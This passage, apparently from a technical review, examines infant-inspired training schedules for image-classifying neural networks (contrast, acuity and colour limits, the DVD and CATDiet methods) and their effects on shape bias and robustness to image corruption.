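| Power | 2% | 0.2% |
| Amplitude | 0.02% | 0.002% |

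In typical photographs, the amplitude of a grating is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. If gratings with one cycle across the image have a contrast of about 20%, those with 10 cycles have about 2% and those with 100 have about 0.2%. A threshold of 2% would remove most gratings above 10 cycles and leave a much simpler picture, while either of the amplitude thresholds would remove almost nothing. Lu and colleagues report that their standard method left visible artefacts in the images, so it must remove a good deal. Most plausibly, therefore, the program compares power and Pmax includes the mean. Anyone who rebuilds the method should check both points in the published code, because the possible thresholds differ by a factor of up to 1,000.

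Including the mean would also make the threshold work more like human vision. If fog halved the contrast of a scene without changing its average brightness, a person would lose sight of the faintest patterns. The program would remove them too, because Pmax would stay the same while every grating got weaker. If Pmax left out the mean, it would shrink along with the gratings, and the program would keep the same ones as before.

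### How deleting weak gratings differs from blurring

Blur and a contrast threshold can have opposite effects on the same picture. In a photograph of a zebra on a lawn, slight unevenness in the grass might contribute a grating with six cycles across the image and 1% contrast, and the zebra's stripes one with 60 cycles and 5% contrast. A blur of σ = 3 keeps 88% of the grass grating's contrast and removes the stripes. A contrast threshold of 2% removes the grass grating and leaves the stripes unchanged.

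DVD applies both limits, and their order can change the final image. With the same blur and threshold, blurring lowers the contrast of a grating with 20 cycles from 6% to 1.5%. The grating disappears if the threshold is applied after the blur, but if the threshold comes first, the grating passes it at 6% and remains in the final image at 1.5%.

Lu and colleagues argue that weak low-frequency components carry mostly texture, but they illustrate this with a few example pictures and don't measure it over a whole dataset. They also suggest that the contrast limit has a more lasting influence because contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity. This complicates the first argument, because fine gratings are usually faint, so a contrast threshold also removes a lot of fine detail, and in DVD-B it does so for much longer than the blur. By the rough estimate above, the threshold at age 4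 still removes most gratings above 14 cycles. By comparison, the blur for a six-month-old's 20/100 vision halves the amplitude only at 28 cycles.

If networks trained with the contrast limit outperform those trained with the blur, the reason could be that the limit preserves strong gratings or that it removes more detail over more epochs. Lu and colleagues trained networks with each limit separately and in every combination, but each limit always had its own strength and pace. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a blur schedule that removes as much from the images at each epoch as the contrast threshold does.

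### Softer versions of the threshold

Deleting every grating below a strict threshold can leave faint stripes in plain areas of the image. The edge of an object is the sum of many gratings that reinforce one another at the edge and cancel out elsewhere, and without the weak ones, the rest no longer cancel completely. The threshold is also abrupt, since a grating just above it keeps its full strength while one just below it disappears. Lu and colleagues therefore tried several alternatives in DVD-B.

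The simplest option is a sigmoid threshold, which multiplies each component by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight rises smoothly around the threshold along an S-shaped curve, so components near the threshold become weaker instead of disappearing or staying intact.

CSF multiplication scales each component by the viewer's sensitivity to its frequency, without applying a threshold. If an infant has a tenth of adult sensitivity at some frequency, multiplying by this relative sensitivity reduces every grating at that frequency to a tenth of its amplitude.

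Frequency pooling works over bands one octave wide. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 10 to 20 cycles across the image. Pooling makes the treatment of each component also depend on its neighbours in the band, which reduces abrupt differences between nearly equal frequencies. Lu and colleagues give no formula for this step, but they report that pooling and CSF multiplication together reduced the visible artefacts.

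The last alternative replaces peak sensitivity with a full CSF that varies with both age and frequency. The standard method uses a single value of C per age, so fine and coarse patterns need the same strength to remain in the image. With a full CSF, patterns need more contrast at frequencies that the simulated viewer sees poorly. Lu and colleagues modelled this curve from 1 to 32 cycles per degree. If a picture spans 15 degrees, as in their acuity rule, that range starts at 15 cycles across the image and extends far beyond the 112 cycles that a 224-pixel image can contain. The range omits the coarsest patterns, which carry much of an object's overall form, so their treatment depends on how the program extends the curve below 1 cycle per degree.

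| Version of DVD-B | What happens to a faint grating | Tests | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | disappears | shape bias, corruptions, adversarial perturbations | 3 |
| Sigmoid threshold | shrinks more than a strong one | shape bias | 1 |
| Full CSF | depends on its frequency as well as its strength | shape bias | 1 |
| CSF multiplication | shrinks by the same factor as a strong one | shape bias | 1 |
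| Frequency pooling | depends partly on neighbouring frequencies | shape bias | 1 |
| CSF multiplication and pooling | shrinks, with smoother changes across frequencies | shape bias, corruptions, adversarial perturbations | 1 |

All versions developed a strong shape bias early in training and largely kept it. Combining CSF multiplication with pooling also produced a pattern of robustness similar to that of the strict threshold. Each alternative was run only once, so moderate differences between them could easily go unnoticed, but the agreement makes it unlikely that artefacts of the strict threshold caused the shape bias.

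The result for CSF multiplication fits poorly with the argument about faint gratings, because this operation, as Lu and colleagues describe it, changes strong and faint gratings of the same frequency by the same proportion, as blur does. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) uses a similar operation to give a simulated infant age-appropriate vision. It multiplies each image's Fourier spectrum by a contrast sensitivity curve that depends on acuity, using acuity data for ages 1 to 24 months, and describes the result as a smooth low-pass filter. The curve is simpler than a real infant's because it omits the reduced sensitivity to very low frequencies.

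If such a filter produces about the same shape bias as a strict threshold, a network can develop that bias without the selective removal of faint gratings. Strong filtering over many epochs would then better explain the contrast limit's effect. A single training run is weak evidence for this conclusion, but it is a reason to run the comparison with a matched blur.

### How closely the images match infant vision

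Lu and colleagues describe the contrast step as an approximate abstraction and concede that neither the threshold nor the softer versions capture the full complexity of human contrast sensitivity. They do not claim that their images show what an infant sees. The contrast sensitivity curves combine limits of the eye and the brain, because the experiments behind them measured only what people could detect. The pace α is also not an estimate of how many hours infants are awake or how many objects they see.

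The starting threshold cannot come directly from infant measurements. Newborns need a contrast of roughly 50% to detect even broad stripes, compared with about 2% for DVD-B under the most plausible reading of its formula. But in a photograph, a high-contrast object is made up of many gratings that each have little contrast. Applying a 50% threshold to every grating would therefore leave the picture almost blank, although a newborn can see large, high-contrast objects.

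The way the threshold falls with age is harder to justify. A viewer whose sensitivity doubles needs half as much contrast, but the formula makes T proportional to 1 − C. Maurer reports that newborns need more than 100 times as much contrast as adults, while Dekker and colleagues' data imply that four-year-olds need about twice as much. The lowest visible contrast therefore falls by about 98% between birth and age 4. In DVD-B, T falls by half over the same period, which lowers the corresponding contrast only from 2% to 1.4%. These DVD-B figures treat C as a proportion of adult sensitivity. If Lu and colleagues rescaled the logarithm of sensitivity instead, the contrast in DVD-B would fall by about 60%, still far less than in children.

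The long duration of the contrast limit is also based on disputed data. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrast sensitivity approaches adult levels at four to six months, which corresponds to epoch 2 or 3 in DVD-B. Dekker and colleagues found later improvement, but mainly at or below 4 cycles per degree, whereas DVD's standard version applies later improvement to every frequency. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that non-visual factors may have affected the measurements.

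These discrepancies matter for the claim that slow development gives people their shape-based vision, because DVD-B keeps its contrast limit close to the newborn level for years longer than the measurements support. Someone who only wants a more robust classifier can ignore them as long as the training works.

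## What training on acuity, contrast and colour limits together achieved

Networks trained on DVD images relied far more on shape than ordinary networks, and they were more robust to every kind of image damage that Lu and colleagues tested. One version also became slightly more accurate on clean pictures. Most of the benefit came from the contrast limit. There is less evidence that the infant-like order matters, because the one experiment on order measured only the use of shape.

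### The networks and their baseline

Most of the experiments trained ResNet-50 on ecoset (1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories), mini-ecoset (280,000 pictures in 112 categories) or ImageNet. Every network trained for 300 epochs. A baseline network with the same architecture trained on the same pictures without the DVD limits. All tests used sharp, full-colour images or corrupted versions of them.

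The training images for both the baseline and the DVD networks received the same random augmentations, which included rotation, brightness changes, conversion to grey and Gaussian blur. DVD's gains are more impressive because the baseline had already trained on some blurred and grey images. But the DVD networks also continued to train on occasional blurred images after their simulated acuity had matured, much as the Visual Acuity Curriculum (VAC) replays earlier blur levels.

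Lu and colleagues trained DVD-B, the balanced version, once without this random blur, and its shape bias was comparable. They did not report corruption tests for that network, so the blur may still have contributed to robustness.

Two other choices by Lu and colleagues affect the comparison. They avoided small random crops, which are common in ImageNet training, because a small crop often cuts off most of an object's outline. This may be partly why their baseline had a shape bias of 0.34, while the ResNet-50 of Geirhos and colleagues had 0.22. They also list a learning rate of 0.0001, about a thousandth of the usual starting value for ResNet-50 with the same optimiser. A baseline with more conventional training might have reached a different accuracy. That could matter for differences of a few points, but it is very unlikely to explain a doubling of shape bias.

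### The trade-off between shape and accuracy

The table compares the baseline with the three versions of DVD: DVD-P, which favours recognition performance, DVD-B, and DVD-S, which favours shape.

| Network | Accuracy on mini-ecoset | Shape bias | Accuracy on ecoset | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.32 | 62.99% | 0.34 |
| DVD-P | similar to baseline | 0.73 | 65.03% | 0.70 |
| DVD-B | about 4.9% lower | 0.82 | about 58.7% | 0.83 |
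| DVD-S | – | 0.94 | – | 0.90 |

On ecoset, DVD-P doubled the baseline's shape bias and gained two points of accuracy. DVD-B lost 4.3 points of accuracy, so it made about 12% more mistakes on clean images than the baseline. DVD-S had the highest shape bias. Lu and colleagues describe its score as within the human range, but that range starts at 0.88, the average for children aged four to six, while adults score about 0.96.

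Much of the trade-off may come from the pace of the schedules. The 25 simulated years take 75 epochs in DVD-P, 150 in DVD-B and 300 in DVD-S. If the remaining epochs used adult-level images, as seems likely, three-quarters of DVD-P's training was on nearly ordinary images, compared with half of DVD-B's and none of DVD-S's. DVD-S would then have had the least opportunity to learn from fine detail.

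On this reading, DVD-P also kept a shape bias of 0.70 through 225 epochs of ordinary images, whereas Jang and Tong's object network lost its tolerance of strong blur within ten epochs of moving to sharper pictures. Shape bias and tolerance of blur differ, and the very low learning rate may also have helped, since small adjustments overwrite less of what a network has learned. Still, the DVD-P result suggests that a temporary limit can have a lasting effect on object recognition.

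Lu and colleagues found that DVD-B substantially increased shape bias in eight architectures besides ResNet-50: AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNet-V2, ResNet-18, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16. Shape bias also rose on all three image collections, and in networks trained without labels by SimCLR and BYOL, which train a network to give similar responses to differently altered copies of the same picture. Each architecture had only one training run, but a chance effect would not appear in all eight.

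The direction of the results is more certain than the exact scores. Lu and colleagues searched for DVD's settings only on mini-ecoset, then used them for other architectures and image collections without further tuning. The shape scores are still probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the same kind of cue-conflict test that guided the choice of settings. Judging by the description of the search, the corruption tests did not guide that choice, so their scores don't have this problem.

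The scores are also medians over the test's 16 object categories, and a median can hide weak categories. A network with a shape bias of 0.9 in nine categories and 0.2 in the other seven would have a median of 0.9 but a mean of 0.59. Lu and colleagues report a median of 0.34 for the baseline in one comparison and an average of about 0.43 in another. DVD-B's median is 0.82, 0.83 or 0.85, depending on the experiment, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

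Over three training runs, DVD-B gave a growing proportion of answers that matched the shape, so its shape bias did not rise only because it gave fewer texture answers. The bias was already strong by epoch 10, equivalent to 20 months of age, and remained fairly stable afterwards. Lu and colleagues compare this with toddlers, who show a shape bias at around two years. But the research they cite concerns how children learn nouns, so the similar timing may be a coincidence.

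Lu and colleagues used Grad-CAM to produce coarse maps of the image regions that most affect a network's score for a category. These regions were spread over the object's shape in DVD-B, but were small patches or parts of the background in the baseline. The maps come from individual example images and a single trained network, so they illustrate the shape scores but add little independent support for them.

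### Sixteen kinds of image damage

Like ImageNet-C, the corruption test has five severities for each type of damage, but its list of types is different. Lu and colleagues report DVD-B's accuracy at high severities as multiples of the baseline's accuracy.

| Family | Types of damage | DVD-B's accuracy relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle | about 2 times |
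| Blur | Gaussian, defocus, motion, zoom | about 2 times |
| Weather | rain, drizzle, snow, icy window | about 2 times |
| Image quality | pixelation, JPEG compression, pixel dropout, wave distortion | 3 to 4 times |

These figures are averages over three training runs, so this is one of the better-supported results. But multiples tend to be largest where the baseline's accuracy is very low. If a baseline classifies 8% of badly pixelated images correctly, tripling that to 24% would still leave about three in four wrong. Doubling accuracy from 30% to 60% would prevent almost twice as many errors. The multiples also can't be converted into a mean corruption error, so they don't show whether DVD protects better than VAC or Jang and Tong's strong blur.

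The improvement on snow is notable because strong blur had not helped with it. However, the list omits fog and changes in brightness or contrast, on which blur training had done poorly. Low-contrast images would have been an obvious test for a method based mainly on a contrast limit. A DVD network might do well on them because it has learned to rely on the strongest patterns in a picture, or badly because its training images often lacked the faint ones.

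In a separate test, Lu and colleagues compared DVD-B with the people whom Jang and Tong had tested on blurred objects and faces. As the blur increased, the baseline's accuracy dropped sharply, while DVD-B's declined about as gradually as the human viewers' did. This comparison used a single trained network. The baseline had also seen some blur in training, so the difference must come from the strength or timing of DVD's limits or from the other two limits, but this test cannot separate these explanations.

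All three versions of DVD did better than the baseline on every type of damage. Robustness mostly increased from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, although this comparison rests on one run per version. DVD-P is the most attractive choice for a practical classifier because it was both more robust than ordinary training and more accurate on clean ecoset images. The two-point accuracy gain came from one run and needs repeating, but even equal accuracy would be better than the result with VAC, which raised clean error in every network that Raj and colleagues tested.

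Lu and colleagues regard this robustness as a natural consequence of shape-based processing. Shape bias and robustness increased together across the three versions, which fits this view, but stronger limits in training could have increased each independently. The stylised-image results that Burgert and colleagues cite against a link between shape bias and robustness are another reason for caution. Comparing networks with the same exposure to degraded images but different shape biases would test the link more directly.

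### Contrast did most of the work

Lu and colleagues trained networks on ecoset with all seven combinations of the three limits to separate their effects. They call these controlled-rearing experiments, after studies in which researchers raise animals under restricted conditions. The table gives the shape biases they report in figures.

| Limits during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.34 |
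| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Acuity, contrast and colour | 0.85 |

By Lu and colleagues' own figures, the contrast limit alone produced about three-quarters of the full method's gain (0.39 of 0.51), although they write in one place that it matched the full method. The acuity limit alone produced about a seventh. The full method also gave the most consistent shape bias across object categories, so the acuity and colour limits probably contribute something.

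Each combination had one training run. DVD-B's score varied little between experiments, so one run is enough to distinguish 0.73 from 0.41. But it doesn't show that colour added anything to acuity, or even that acuity alone had an effect, since the baseline averaged 0.43 in another comparison, higher than the acuity network's 0.41.

The robustness results followed the same pattern, again with one run per network. Limiting contrast alone helped with most types of image damage. Limiting only acuity or only colour helped with JPEG compression and some forms of blur, especially motion and defocus blur, but hardly at all with noise or weather effects. Combining all three limits gave the strongest protection and covered the widest range of damage.

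Lu and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers overestimated the importance of acuity and overlooked contrast. This is well supported for DVD's own schedule, but as a general claim about blur it conflicts with Jang and Tong's results. Their strong mixture had no contrast limit, yet it produced a much higher shape bias than DVD's acuity limit did and also helped with noise. The most likely reason is that it kept heavy blur until the end of training, unlike DVD-B. Jang and Tong also used grey images throughout, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since colour limits did little in the DVD experiments. The weak result for acuity therefore shows that a short period of heavy blur achieves little, not that blur is a poor way of producing shape bias. This is consistent with the forgetting in earlier blur-to-sharp experiments.

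*Learning to See Through a Baby’s Eyes*, which also imitates infant vision, combines limits on colour and acuity with temporally continuous video. It has no contrast limit, so it cannot independently test the most important finding about DVD.

### Shuffling the simulated ages

DVD might work simply because it exposes a network to many kinds of degraded image. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained a network with the same range of acuity, contrast and colour limits as DVD-B, but in random order. This is a better control than the alternative schedules in the VAC experiments, which changed the amount of blur as well as its order.

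After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in chronological order had a markedly higher shape bias than the one trained in shuffled order, and the gap persisted. In the middle and later parts of training, it also gave more answers that matched the shape and fewer that matched the texture. Both results are averages over three runs.

The comparison halfway through training is not quite fair, because by then the chronological network had seen all of the most heavily degraded images and the shuffled network only some of them. The difference at the end of the schedule is better evidence, because their total exposure was then the same. The chronological network still relied more on shape, even though its schedule ended with full detail, which should encourage the use of texture if a network mainly reflects its most recent images.

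This is the best evidence so far that the infant-like order itself can help an object classifier, but it doesn't show whether the order improves robustness to noise, blur and weather. Lu and colleagues report only shape results for the shuffled network, which may have been just as robust to these as the chronological one. In the VAC experiments, a constant mixture achieved nearly all of the robustness gain.

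Second, DVD assigns one age to each epoch, so shuffling the ages most likely meant that the network saw a whole epoch of newborn-like images, then perhaps one of nearly adult images. Such large jumps could themselves disturb learning. Katzhendler and Weinshall, Yoshihara and colleagues, and Jang and Tong instead mixed blurred and sharp images within an epoch, which lets a network learn from both at once. A stronger control would draw a random age for each image, from the same overall distribution as DVD-B, and measure accuracy, shape bias and robustness.

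Lu and colleagues also make an argument about people that does not depend on this control. A network can finish training before it is tested, but a child has to use its vision while it is still learning. If poor vision is useful for learning, it does the least harm in infancy, when parents take care of the child. Random periods of poor vision throughout life would do more harm, even if they helped learning just as much. Like the earlier reply to Katzhendler and Weinshall, this argument defends the infant order for people but not for networks.

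### Shapes hidden in scenes

Cue-conflict images are a weak test of whether a network can combine separate parts into a whole. In *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) call this ability configural shape processing and argue that even networks with a shape bias struggle with it.

Lu and colleagues tested it with IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures of scenes with hidden shapes that they had also used for the stylised-image network. The pictures cover 16 shapes and 11 kinds of scene, including a forest, a museum and Times Square. For example, the houses and streets of a medieval village might be arranged to look like a cat from a distance. Each network chose among the 1,000 ImageNet labels, which the researchers then grouped into shapes and scenes. Shape recall is the percentage of pictures for which the label matched the hidden shape, and scene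 recall is the percentage for which it matched the scene.

| Model | Shape recall | Scene recall |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 baseline | 8.71% | about 60% |
| DVD-P | 16.43% | 46.32% |
| DVD-S | 36.21% | 20.07% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 17.13% | about 60% |
| CLIP-RN50, trained on captioned images | 16.72% | about 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.24% | about 60% |
| GPT-4o | 15.17% | about 60% |
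| Llama 4 Scout | 12.47% | about 60% |

Lu and colleagues give the scene figure of "about 60%" as a single approximate value for the other models as a group. DVD-S, here trained on ImageNet, found the hidden shape about four times as often as the baseline. In two-dimensional maps of the networks' internal responses, the pictures were also grouped by hidden shape for DVD-S, but mostly by scene for the ordinary, CLIP and stylised-image networks. Since the cue-conflict scores of stylised-image networks had not carried over to this test, the DVD-S result is stronger evidence of a change in shape processing than its shape bias alone.

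DVD-S gained less in shape recall than it lost in scene recall. If no label counts as both a shape and a scene, its answers matched neither in about 44% of cases, compared with roughly 31% for the baseline. Its shift from scenes to shapes therefore came partly from better shape recognition and partly from worse scene recognition. Of the two DVD versions in the table, only DVD-S clearly beat the other models. DVD-P, which lost no accuracy on ecoset, doubled the baseline's shape recall but did no better than the large transformer.

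The comparison with the three chatbots is weak evidence of how well they can recognise a hidden shape. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted these models to look for the shape, but the prompt they print asks only for the most fitting ImageNet label. A chatbot that labels a village as a village has followed that prompt correctly, so the test measures which of two correct descriptions a model gives. A prompt that mentioned the shape could change the answer. All three chatbots have since been superseded, so the claim that DVD outperforms leading AI models applies to an earlier generation.

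Other tests could show whether DVD networks combine parts into wholes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses images whose pieces form a different picture when rearranged. A network that only recognises the pieces cannot tell the two arrangements apart. Such a test would complement IllusionBench, where a network can score higher just by ignoring fine detail.

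### Silhouettes and crosses

A much broader comparison appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their team at New York University compared people with more than 200 neural networks of many designs and training methods. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur. In others, many small copies of objects filled the whole image, which preserved the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline.

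No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Those trained on images together with text had more human-like accuracy overall, which agrees with Burgert and colleagues' finding that such models came closest to human behaviour in their tests. But this advantage disappeared when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

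In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still named the shapes easily, but most of the networks failed and gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail" for the outline of a cat or a butterfly.

This supports the premise behind DVD, that training on very many ordinary photographs does not by itself produce human-like use of shape. It is not direct evidence of whether DVD solves the problem. dpa-AFX, EFE's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* and Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) all report the study without mentioning a network trained with DVD.

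The cross-filled outlines would be a demanding test for a DVD-trained model. If the crosses are evenly spaced, they form a repeating pattern made up of a few strong gratings. DVD's contrast limit preserves strong gratings however fine they are, and the blur that would remove small crosses lasts for only a few epochs in DVD-B. The training may therefore have done little to discourage an answer like "chain mail". However, cue-conflict images also fill an outline with a foreign texture, and DVD-S followed the shape in those images about nine times out of ten. The DVD code is public, so other researchers can test which prediction is right.

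## Grey images before coloured ones, with and without blur

Limiting colour alone did little in the DVD experiments of Lu and colleagues. Other researchers found larger benefits when they restricted colour in different ways or tested their networks on pictures with altered colours. Most of them also changed something else, so it is hard to tell how much limiting colour contributed.

### What a grey copy keeps

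A colour image stores three values for every pixel: red (R), green (G) and blue (B). The usual conversion to grey replaces them with a single luminance value,

0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

which estimates how bright the pixel looks to a person. Outlines and textures remain visible if they differ in brightness from their surroundings, while differences in hue disappear. A pure red of (255, 0, 0) and a dark green of (0, 130, 0) both become a grey of 76, so a red apple would lose its outline against leaves of that green.

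To restore colour gradually, a training program can blend the coloured image I_c with its grey copy I_g:

s · I_c + (1 − s) · I_g.

The blend ratio s runs from 0 (grey) to 1 (full colour). Lowering s reduces all colour differences by the same proportion without changing luminance. At s = 0.2, pure red becomes (112, 61, 61), a dull brownish red with the same luminance of 76, and the gap between its strongest and weakest channels shrinks from 255 to 51. Unlike blur, blending preserves fine detail such as fur, so there is no obvious reason why grey images alone should make a network prefer shape to texture.

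Networks depend on colour more for some recognition tasks than for others. *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology* reviews an experiment in which networks trained on coloured images had to classify grey ones. Their error rate rose by about 8% on CIFAR-10 and by more on CIFAR-100, especially for categories defined mainly by colour. Removing colour made little difference when the task was to tell people from background.

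### Children who gained sight late

*Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (Marin Vogelsang and colleagues, 2024) extended the 2018 argument about blur by Lukas Vogelsang's team to colour. The cones, the cells that colour vision depends on, are immature at birth, so newborns have to rely mainly on differences in brightness. Children who gain sight years later through cataract surgery already have mature cones and skip this stage. According to *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, these children recognised grey images much less well than coloured ones. A general weakness in recognising objects would have affected both kinds of image, so the difference suggests an unusual dependence on colour.

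*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training networks on grey images first and full-colour images later made them more robust to the removal or alteration of colour. This order also produced first-layer filters that relied more on luminance.

The benefit probably lasts because a coloured image contains all the luminance information of its grey copy, so a network that has learned to use this information can keep using it when it trains on coloured images. Similarly, sharp faces still contain the low frequencies that a network has learned from blurred ones. But a network that started with grey images has also been trained on the kind of image used in a grey test, so its advantage over a network trained only in colour could come from this exposure rather than the order of training.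 The natural comparison is with a network that sees a random mixture of grey and coloured images throughout training, which many augmentation recipes already provide.

### Early blur that helped only without colour

Jinsi and colleagues tested whether poor early vision helps a network learn categories, and whether colour affects the answer. They trained ResNet-50 on ecoset with three blur schedules, using coloured images and grey ones for each, and repeated each of the six conditions ten times. In one schedule the images were sharp throughout. In the other two, the blur started at σ = 5 and decreased until the images were practically sharp after 50 of the 300 epochs. One of these reduced σ by the same amount each epoch, and the other reduced it faster at first.

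With grey images, both blur schedules led to higher accuracy than sharp images throughout. The steady schedule did slightly better, and its advantage lasted until the end of training. With coloured images, early blur helped little. Jinsi and colleagues suggest that a network that has colour relies on it for part of the task and needs coarse shape less.

Jinsi and colleagues then trained the finished networks on a second task, classifying sharp ImageNet pictures, for another 150 epochs. The grey networks saw grey images and the colour networks saw coloured ones. Among the grey networks, those that had started with blur again did better, on both broad categories and narrow ones such as dog breeds. The improvement on narrow categories is surprising because breeds differ mostly in fine detail. Among the colour networks, the blur schedule again made little difference.

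These results measure accuracy on undamaged images, so they are not direct evidence about robustness. They also don't test a change from grey to colour, because each network was given only one kind of image throughout. The grey networks were less accurate overall than the colour networks, so accuracy alone is not a reason to use this method.

Using grey images does not by itself make early blur useful. Jang and Tong's object networks also learned from grey images, and starting with blur did not improve their accuracy on sharp objects. Jinsi and colleagues point to differences in the categories and training settings. Their own effect was sensitive to those settings. When they lowered the learning rate during training, as is usual, all the networks performed similarly regardless of blur. They also chose the 50-epoch blur period because it gave the most robust results in pilot tests. Early blur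 may therefore mainly help networks whose training is otherwise far from optimal.

### Grey and blurred at the same time

Infants have poor acuity and poor colour vision during the same months. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues propose that this overlap helps explain the visual system's division between magnocellular cells, which respond to coarse patterns and are mostly insensitive to colour, and parvocellular cells, which respond to finer detail and mostly distinguish colours. If cells that develop early in life receive only coarse, nearly colourless input, they might become both tuned to coarse patterns and insensitive to colour.

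To test this, Vogelsang and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet for 100 epochs with grey, low-resolution images and then for 100 epochs with sharp, coloured ones. They trained a control network on sharp, coloured images for all 200 epochs. They enlarged the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 22 × 22 pixels and reduced their number from 96 to 48, which made the filters easier to measure. They repeated the training five times.

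The network that started with degraded images developed a group of filters tuned to low frequencies and insensitive to colour, like magnocellular cells. The control had no such group, and its few colour-insensitive filters were tuned to high frequencies. The difference persisted through 100 epochs of ordinary training. It also appeared with filters of the normal size and number, with half as many epochs and with a falling learning rate.

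The same network lost less accuracy when colour was removed from the images. Its units responded more similarly to the grey and coloured versions of a picture, and to the sharp and blurred versions.

It also relied more on shape. *An account of the genesis of the parvo- and magnocellular division*, an earlier conference paper by the same team (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2024), gives the percentages of answers on cue-conflict images. The last column of the table shows the shape bias calculated from these percentages with the usual formula.

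| Network | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and coloured throughout | 22.4% | 23.4% | 0.49 |
| Grey and blurred first | 31.1% | 10.0% | 0.76 |
| Grey and blurred first, minus the 10 least colour-sensitive filters | 7.8% | 4.3% | 0.64 |
| Grey and blurred first, minus the 10 most colour-sensitive filters | 23.4% | 10.2% | 0.70 |

Removing the network's ten least colour-sensitive filters showed that it depended heavily on them, but not that they serve shape in particular. Vogelsang and colleagues conclude that these magnocellular-like filters produce the shape bias, because removing them almost eliminated it. But random guessing among 16 categories matches the shape in about 6% of cases and the texture in another 6%, and without the filters the network was close to that level on both, so it had lost the ability to recognise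 almost anything in these images.

Shape bias rose from 0.49 to 0.76, a much larger increase than Lu and colleagues obtained by limiting acuity and colour together (from 0.34 to 0.44). A likely reason is that the degraded images took up half of the training here, while DVD's heavy blur lasted only a few epochs. However, Yoshihara and colleagues blurred images for the first two-thirds of training and raised shape bias only slightly. Their images were coloured, so the lack of colour may have contributed to the larger effect here, as it did for Jinsi and colleagues. Separating the effects of blur and lack of colour would require training one network that starts with grey, sharp images and another that starts with blurred, coloured ones.

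### Colour, acuity and continuity without labels

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did separate them. Its method, CATDiet, combines limits on colour and acuity with a third feature of infant vision, the smooth change of a scene over time. It trains models without labels, because infants learn to see without anyone naming each object.

The main experiments used CO3D, a collection of videos in which the camera circles a single object. Cai and colleagues chose ten categories with about 4,500 objects in total and took ten frames from each training video, about 36 degrees apart. After training the network, they trained a linear classifier to predict the categories from the network's features.

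The colour schedule and the acuity schedule each have five stages and last 30 epochs. CATDiet runs them at the same time, which produces eight combined stages. *Supplementary Material for Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2026) gives the full settings. All images are 224 pixels wide.

| Epochs | Blur (σ in pixels) | Blend ratio s |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4 | 0.20–0.36 |
| 11–16 | 3 | 0.36–0.52 |
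| 17 | 2 | 0.36–0.52 |
| 18–22 | 2 | 0.52–0.68 |
| 23 | 1 | 0.52–0.68 |
| 24–25 | 1 | 0.68–0.84 |
| 26–28 | 0 | 0.68–0.84 |
| 29–30 | 0 | 0.84–1.00 |

For each image, the program draws s at random from the range for that stage. The images are never completely grey, and on average they keep about half of their colour.

The most degraded stage is the longest in CATDiet but the shortest in the Visual Acuity Curriculum, where each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. Both schedules are described as following infant development. The exact timing had a small effect in a test with a vision transformer. Reversing the lengths of CATDiet's stages but not their order lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 63.1%, and making the stages equally long lowered it to 62.4%.

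Temporal continuity is a different kind of restriction, because it changes what the network has to learn and not what the images look like. SimCLR, one of the two training methods, normally matches only altered copies of a single picture. Cai and colleagues also reward similar responses to neighbouring video frames, which usually show the same object from a slightly different angle. For two images i and j that should match, the loss is

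−log [ exp(c_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(c_ik/τ) ].

Here c is the similarity between the network's responses to two images, and the sum runs over all the images in the batch that the network compares with i. The loss is small when i resembles j much more than the others. Lowering the temperature τ makes small differences in similarity count more. A difference of 0.2 changes the ratio between two terms by a factor of 1.5 at τ = 0.5 and by a factor of 7.4 at τ = 0.1.

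The table gives results for a ResNet trained with SimCLR. The mCE here is normalised by AlexNet's errors, so it isn't comparable with the plain averages for the Visual Acuity Curriculum.

| Training | mCE | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Colour schedule | 84.4 | 68.5% |
| Acuity schedule | 86.7 | 55.8% |
| Temporal continuity | 86.2 | 60.9% |
| All three | 72.3 | 72.4% |

The colour restriction gave the best result of the three on both measures. Compared with a network trained on unaltered images, which scored 90.8, the three restrictions gained 6.4, 4.1 and 4.6 points separately, or 15.1 in total, and 18.5 points when combined. Cai and colleagues write that the combination achieves more than the sum of its parts, but on these figures the effects roughly add up, with a modest extra gain at most.

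### Was it the order of the colours?

Cai and colleagues tested the colour schedule against several controls. In the shuffled control, they merged the images from all five stages and drew every batch at random from the mixture. This tests the effect of order better than the DVD control, which most likely shuffled whole epochs. They measured robustness to corruptions instead of shape bias.

| Order of colour | mCE |
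|---|---|
| Weak to full | 84.4 |
| Shuffled | 87.3 |
| Full throughout | 90.8 |
| Full to weak | 95.2 |

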